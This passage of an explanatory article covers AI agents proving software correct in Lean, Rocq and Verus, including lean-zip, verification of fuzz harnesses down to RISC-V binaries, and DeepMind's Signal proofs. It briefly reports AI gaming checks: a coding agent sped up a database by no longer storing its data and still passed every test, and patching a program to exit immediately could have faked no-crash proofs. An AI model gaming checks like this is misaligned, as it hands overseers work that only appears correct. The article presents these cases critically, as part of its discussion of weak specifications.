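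Flaws outside the kernel can also mislead people about whether a proof passed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 putting check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a low-level string function. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### Checking a proof more than once

The soundness defects described earlier, which Lean's developers patched in 2026, were in the kernel itself. Additional ordinary testing might not have prevented them. Carneiro observes that soundness bugs are rare and tend to come from errors the developer never thought of, so nobody writes tests for them.

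The remedy is to check the same proof with independent programs, which comparator can do. Lean can export a finished proof as data, and another program can then check every step without running any of the code that produced the proof.

Independent proof checkers, or kernels, are feasible because they can be small. In The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, de Moura puts a fast kernel at about 5,000 lines and says one person should be able to write it. Kernels now exist in C++, Rust and Lean, and Lean's developers run a public website where anyone can submit another. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

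De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that two of the checkers are themselves verified and a third is on the way. Carneiro reports that work to verify Lean4Lean, the checker written in Lean, has already exposed one soundness bug.

These checks are not yet routine. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-generated Lean code is informative only after certain tests, and that nobody had systematically run them on those papers. Checking lean-zip's proofs with more kernels would have made its theorems more trustworthy, but it would not have revealed either of the bugs Gopinathan found.

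### Rewriting code for speed

De Moura argues that proofs, besides preventing bugs, let agents optimise code safely. Programmers often avoid clever optimisations because a subtle mistake may pass every test. If an agent has to prove the required properties again after each change, it can try any optimisation, and people do not need to read every version.

A slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one. Suppose that the round trip holds for a simple compressor and that an agent writes a faster one:

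```
already proved:  decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)
new proof:       compressFast(d, ℓ) = compress(d, ℓ)
conclusion:      decompress(compressFast(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)
```

The middle line requires the two compressors to produce identical output. That is often too strict, because a faster compressor may pick different repeats to refer back to. When the outputs differ, the agent has to prove the round trip for the new compressor directly.

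Until recently this would have taken too much work. In his interview with The Peterman Post, de Moura says verifying a program used to take about ten times as long as writing it, and that each later change required more work on the proofs. He now uses AI to repair proofs that he did not write and has not studied.

ImperialViolet's *zstd lean* (2026), which describes a Lean decompressor for the newer Zstandard format, gives a reason why this works. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so a model can replace one with another, however ugly, without affecting the program. People previously had to structure proofs carefully so they would survive changes to the code, and models may make much of that effort unnecessary. Complicated proofs can still make the checker run out of memory, although the models avoided this in the blog's limited tests.

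The main evidence for de Moura's argument is lean-zip, which agents have repeatedly optimised while keeping the proofs intact. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, cites a published benchmark in which lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, 21% less than the 5.77 seconds a Rust library took. Other highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

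So the agents wrote proved code that was competitive on speed, an achievement in a language that few people choose for speed. But this is one benchmark of a project run by de Moura's own colleagues, and it doesn't show that the proofs made the agents faster. Showing that would require a comparison with agents that optimised the same library using only tests.

The round-trip theorem is also a loose guardrail for this purpose. The fastest compressor that satisfies it returns the data unchanged, so somebody has to measure output size as well as running time. Lorica describes a similar case, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. Requiring a proof that stored data can be read back would have stopped that agent.

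De Moura also says in the Peterman interview that once people have proved a property, "there's no point testing anymore". This is reasonable for the property itself, and he adds that verification complements testing. Fuzzing lean-zip was worthwhile because it tested the whole program, including the parts that no theorem covered.

Gopinathan has since provided some of the best evidence for de Moura's argument. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (2026), agents wrote and tuned 1,053 lines of assembly code for a counting game in which certain numbers become words. The program produced at least 334 gigabytes per second, against a human record of 224, and it also beat the fastest recorded human run on the same machine. One Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints, on up to 64 threads. Unlike the round-trip theorem, it fixes the exact output, so agents can optimise only how the program produces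 it. Because the program is in assembly, the proof depends on a formal model of the processor rather than Lean's compiler and runtime.

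## Proofs about compiled machine code

The agents that optimised FizzBuzz wrote it in assembly, so their theorem was about machine instructions. Most programs become machine instructions only when a compiler turns their source code into a binary, the file of instructions that a processor runs. A proof about the binary holds even if the compiler made a mistake.

A proof about source code relies on a formal account of what the language means and on a compiler that preserves that meaning. Rust's compiler is supposed to guarantee that code without the keyword `unsafe` never touches invalid memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to look for errors in software rules like this one. Claude found dozens of counterexamples when the team asked it to prove the guarantee, according to Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year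 Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026). One was a five-line program without `unsafe` that reads memory after releasing it. The bug responsible had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

The trusted base of a proof about a binary contains a formal model of the processor and usually one of the operating system, but not the source language or the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, expects a processor to be easier to model than a high-level language, and points out that one processor model works for every language that compiles to that processor.

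Like the RV32I interpreter, the model has a function, here called `step`, that turns one machine state into the next. A standard way to prove that a program never crashes is to find a condition `Inv` on states and prove three statements:

```
start:    Inv holds when the program begins, for every allowed input
step:     if Inv holds in state s, it also holds in step(s)
safety:   if Inv holds in state s, then s is not a crash
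```

The reasoning is the same as for a loop invariant in Dafny, but harder because a binary has no lists or variable names, so the condition has to specify which bytes make up a list and which register points to it.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied this approach to existing open-source libraries in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). They avoided writing a specification for each library by reusing tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Each test has a harness, a small function that passes generated data to the library:

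```
int fuzz_test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The pipeline in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) turns the harness into a theorem. It first compiles the harness and library into one program for RISC-V processors. It also adds AddressSanitizer and a similar tool, so that invalid memory accesses and operations that C leaves undefined cause crashes.

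A tool then combines the binary with Theorem's models of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and generates a statement of this form without human help:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,
    every response of the operating system in the model,
    and every memory layout in the model:

        the program, run on x, ends normally
```

Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. There are more than 2^500,000,000 inputs below the limit, so fuzzing could not try them all. The limit is a setting, and the team can raise it by generating a new statement and proving it again.

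"Ends normally" can cover more than memory safety. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. For those, the theorem includes the round-trip property that Claude proved for lean-zip.

Claude proved such statements for 239 harnesses, or entry points, in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read the proofs, but at ten tokens per line, writing out 180 million lines would take 1.8 billion tokens, not counting failed attempts. Lim and colleagues say the method still needs improvements, including lower token costs and the reuse of proofs for code that several libraries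 share.

The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to generate. Another was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the new binary. Allowing patches gave it an easy way to cheat, since a program patched to exit immediately never crashes. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proofs of which inputs a patch affects, and logged every patch for an audit.

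Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published definition of the zlib format. The round-trip theorem for lean-zip does not establish this kind of conformance to a published format.

### What a harness leaves out

A fuzz harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order. Lim and colleagues, who work on fuzzing themselves, show with an invented library why this makes for a weak specification. Its `read` function copies the next part of a stream of data:

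```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.size:  return 0
    if len > h.size:    len = h.size       // should be h.size - h.pos
    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
```

The harness opens a stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. `h.pos` is 0 when the read starts, so the faulty limit equals the correct one, and the no-crash theorem is true for every input. But the theorem doesn't cover reading a stream in pieces, which is ordinary. For example, a program that makes two 40-byte reads from a 64-byte stream starts the second at position 40 and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end.

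Lim and colleagues then examined 29 libraries with published proofs. On average, a library's harnesses named only 22.1% of the functions it offers to other programs. The share was 58.0% for zlib, 6.5% for the data-format library cJSON and 0.8% for the networking library pupnp. Even a harness that calls every function once can miss a bug that takes two calls to trigger.

Their alternative is a verification harness that treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, such as opening a stream, reading a given number of bytes or closing the stream. It skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. A proof that the harness never crashes therefore covers every permitted sequence of calls. An agent workflow extracts the rules from the code and documentation and writes the harness, which the researchers then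 review. Average coverage rose to 89.3%.

Nobody has yet proved these stronger theorems. They will be harder to prove because the new harnesses allow arbitrarily long sequences in which each call depends on the earlier ones, whereas the original harnesses start from a fresh library state each time. For the invented library, the proof needs the invariant that `h.pos` never exceeds `h.size`, which the faulty code breaks. The new harnesses are already useful for ordinary fuzzing, where they have exposed new bugs.

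### A different binary from the one people use

The proofs cover single-threaded RISC-V programs with static linking, which puts all library code into one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared code as the program starts, so their binary differs from the one Claude verified. To apply the result to their own binary, they have to assume that another compiler preserved the behaviour of the same source code, which puts a compiler back in the trusted base. Many of the bugs Claude fixed were presumably in the source, however, so those fixes help on every processor.

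*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt by Zellic, a security company, and V12 to close this gap with a Lean model of x86 programs under Linux. Both the processor and glibc, the C library that most Linux systems use, make this difficult. The glibc text-comparison function for the chosen processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the version in musl, the smaller C library used in the RISC-V proofs, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. A plain C program with glibc on x86 also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code starts.

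Leip's team has proved that a security property holds for one x86 program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem relies on a particular processor model and assumes that every request to Linux for memory succeeds. It does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up. The work began in September 2026 and so far covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs.

### A Python interpreter that Claude wrote

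People wrote most of the code in the OSS-Fuzz libraries, so those results mainly concern Claude's ability to prove things about code it didn't write. In the same study, Claude also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python, and a proof in Verus that this interpreter behaves like CPython, the standard Python interpreter.

Verus works much like Dafny, except that the verified code is ordinary Rust. Here is an invented example of a mistake that such a check would catch in an interpreter:

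```
fn floor_div(a: i64, b: i64) -> (q: i64)
    requires 0 < b
    ensures  q * b <= a < q * b + b
{
    a / b
}
```

Python's whole-number division rounds down, so −7 divided by 2 is −4. Rust rounds towards zero and returns −3. The postcondition excludes −3 because −3 · 2 = −6, which is greater than −7. The type checker rejects the function until the model corrects the rounding.

Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, compares the two languages by writing the same small data structure in both. It stores a set of numbers below d as single bits in 64-bit words, so it has to calculate how many words it needs:

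```
Verus:   d / 64 + if d % 64 != 0 { 1 } else { 0 }
Lean:    (d + 63) / 64
```

The Lean formula is shorter because d is an unbounded natural number there. In Rust, d is a machine integer, and d + 63 would overflow for the largest values. Verus checks for overflow, so it would reject the shorter formula unless the programmer also limited d. In the Lean version, the array's type specifies the required number of words. The Rust version stores d alongside the array and needs a separate condition to relate the array's length to d. Crichton wrote most of the specifications by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs.

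For Claude's interpreter, the hardest part to get right is the specification. If its author wrongly believed that Python's integer division rounds towards zero, code that divides incorrectly would still meet the specification. There is also no definitive document to consult. Andrews and Zhang explain in *Formalizing CPython* (2026) that the manual leaves out many odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while Python is searching for it, so in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does.

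To check the interpreter against CPython, the team ran both on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 differences, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. This test complements the proof, which covers every program in the subset but compares the interpreter only with a formal model of Python. However, the random programs may rarely reach the cases that the manual leaves out. And as on VeriContest, a program can pass every test with a weak specification.

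Andrews and Zhang show how much work an accurate model takes. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving theorems about it. A second agent had to approve each function. After 613,318 lines of Lean, the accepted functions covered 16% of CPython. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. An interpreter that matched CPython perfectly would have to reproduce those faults, so whoever writes the specification also has to decide which behaviour is worth copying.

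The proof of Claude's interpreter covers its Rust source, so its trusted base includes Verus, the SMT solver and the Rust compiler. Agents can avoid the compiler by writing machine-level code. A research note from zkSecurity describes using Claude Code to write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean, without C or Rust. The programs run inside systems like SP1 Hypercube, where errors are very hard to diagnose afterwards. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, but the work of writing the proofs had put off the note's author.

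### Security properties of Signal

A program that sends private messages without encrypting them may never crash, so proving that a messaging service won't crash is of little use. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code works on properties closer to what users of the messenger Signal care about. DeepMind announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) that its agents had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

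A small coding error can defeat a sound protocol design. If the protocol requires a new key for each message and the program uses the same key twice, for instance, the messages may be exposed. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts chose the properties and that agents based on the model Gemini Carbon wrote the Lean proofs in four weeks. Employees of Signal commented on the method.

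Reports of the proof's size differ. DeepMind's announcement gives more than three million lines, Schock more than six million, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) about 6.5 million. The figures may cover different sets of files. The proof files are public, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026), so others can count the lines and check the proofs.

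The amount of code people had to review matters more, and Schock puts it at about 1% of the codebase. If the codebase includes the Lean files, that is between 30,000 and 65,000 lines, which is still a lot to search for a subtle mistake.

DeepMind also tested whether the specification could catch real errors by putting two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are good evidence that the specification isn't empty, because an empty specification can't be violated. The test serves the same purpose as checking a Dafny-style postcondition against wrong answers. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the specification may still allow other kinds of attack.

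The binary was a small test program for one-to-one conversations. It did not include all of libsignal, Signal's library, let alone the app's screens, contact lists and backups. The proofs also have to assume that Signal's ciphers are hard to break, since nobody has proved this.

### Translating Rust into Lean

Another project, Signal Shot, works on Signal at the source-code level. A June 2026 presentation from Lean describes it as a joint effort by Signal, the nonprofit Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation. The project uses Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean.

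The pipeline by Klaus and colleagues for cryptographic code uses Aeneas too, and an alternative called Hax. Aeneas can produce short, readable Lean because Rust prevents one part of a program from changing a value while another part is using it. The translator can therefore treat a change to memory as a pure function that returns a new value, and a proof never has to mention memory. Each translated function has one of three outcomes:

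```
ok r      the function returns r
fail      the program stops with an error
div       the function never returns
```

One of their examples, slightly simplified, takes two heights and a maximum:

```
fold(current, final, max):
    distance = current - final
    return the smaller of distance and max
```

The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about the case where the outcome is `ok r`. The first is that `r` is at most `max`, and the second is that `r` is at most the distance between the heights. Aleph found that the first theorem holds without assuming that `current` exceeds `final`, because when it doesn't, the subtraction may fail, and then there is no result to check. Both theorems apply only when the outcome is `ok r`, so neither guarantees that the function avoids an error.

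The example also shows where a translation can differ from a binary. In the Lean version, a subtraction produces `fail` if the result would be negative. Rust programs compiled for release do not check for this by default, so the result wraps around to a very large number. A proof about the binary would be based on what the compiled instructions do.

In May 2026, people still had to find loop invariants, choose algebraic lemmas and decide what to assume about outside code. Claude's later success on VeriContest suggests that models can now do more of the first two tasks. Deciding what to assume is still part of specifying the code. The pipeline also excludes code marked `unsafe`, which Rust programmers use for operations whose safety the compiler cannot check.

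This route depends on the translator being correct, and the Ethereum Foundation adds that any later compilation must preserve the meaning of the translated code. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between some Rust programs and their Hax translations, and they used only simpler code for which Hax is reliable. The compiler bug that Claude found is a problem for Aeneas in particular. Aeneas assumes that programs follow Rust's memory rules, so if the compiler accepts a program that breaks them, the Lean version may not match what the program does.

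A mechanical translator is still safer than asking a language model to rewrite the code in Lean. Tolmach and Klaus note that correcting a faulty translation rule once fixes every program that uses it. A model may make a different mistake each time. Proofs about translated source are also easier to keep when the code is recompiled for another processor, whereas a proof about a binary applies only to that exact file.

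### Naming the property instead of the program

Keles welcomes proofs about binaries but thinks they solve only a small part of the problem. The models of the processor and of Linux still need checking, and someone still has to decide what to prove. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved about a particular program.

Keles thinks the shorthand "verified" used to do less harm. When researchers applied it to the CompCert compiler or the seL4 operating-system kernel, readers could assume that the theorems were substantial. The proofs had taken years, the researchers' reputations depended on them, and other experts had reviewed the work and built on it. Even so, both systems had bugs. He estimates that AI may have increased the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, and reviewers cannot give all of it the same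 attention.

He credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating the limits of their proofs and what readers have to trust. Their results can be described in his terms:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The program ends normally on every input under 64 MB | Security properties that the team chose |
| Program | 239 fuzz harnesses, compiled with their libraries for RISC-V | A compiled test program for one-to-one messages |
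| Main assumptions | The models of RISC-V and Linux, and Rocq's kernel | The machine model, strong ciphers and Lean's kernel |

Some titles overstate what was proved. The title of DeepMind's announcement refers to a formal verification of "Signal's Protocol", although the proofs cover selected properties of a test program. The news headline *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise implies a proof of the whole protocol. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) implies that Claude verified whole libraries, while *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) names both the property and the entry points.

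Some verification companies, including Cryspen, the company behind Hax, have reached a similar conclusion about their own work. In February 2026, Cryspen began revising its documentation to state more clearly what it had verified, against which specifications and under which assumptions (Bhargavan, 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, written for Cryspen).

Precise labels would have prevented much of the argument over lean-zip, but they don't make a weak property stronger. A user who reads that a harness never crashes still needs to know that the harness calls `read` only once. For some software, Keles doubts that a precise overall property exists. A mathematician can write down the rules of a database, but a user interface also depends on taste and its users' expectations, so people can prove particular facts about it but not that it is correct.
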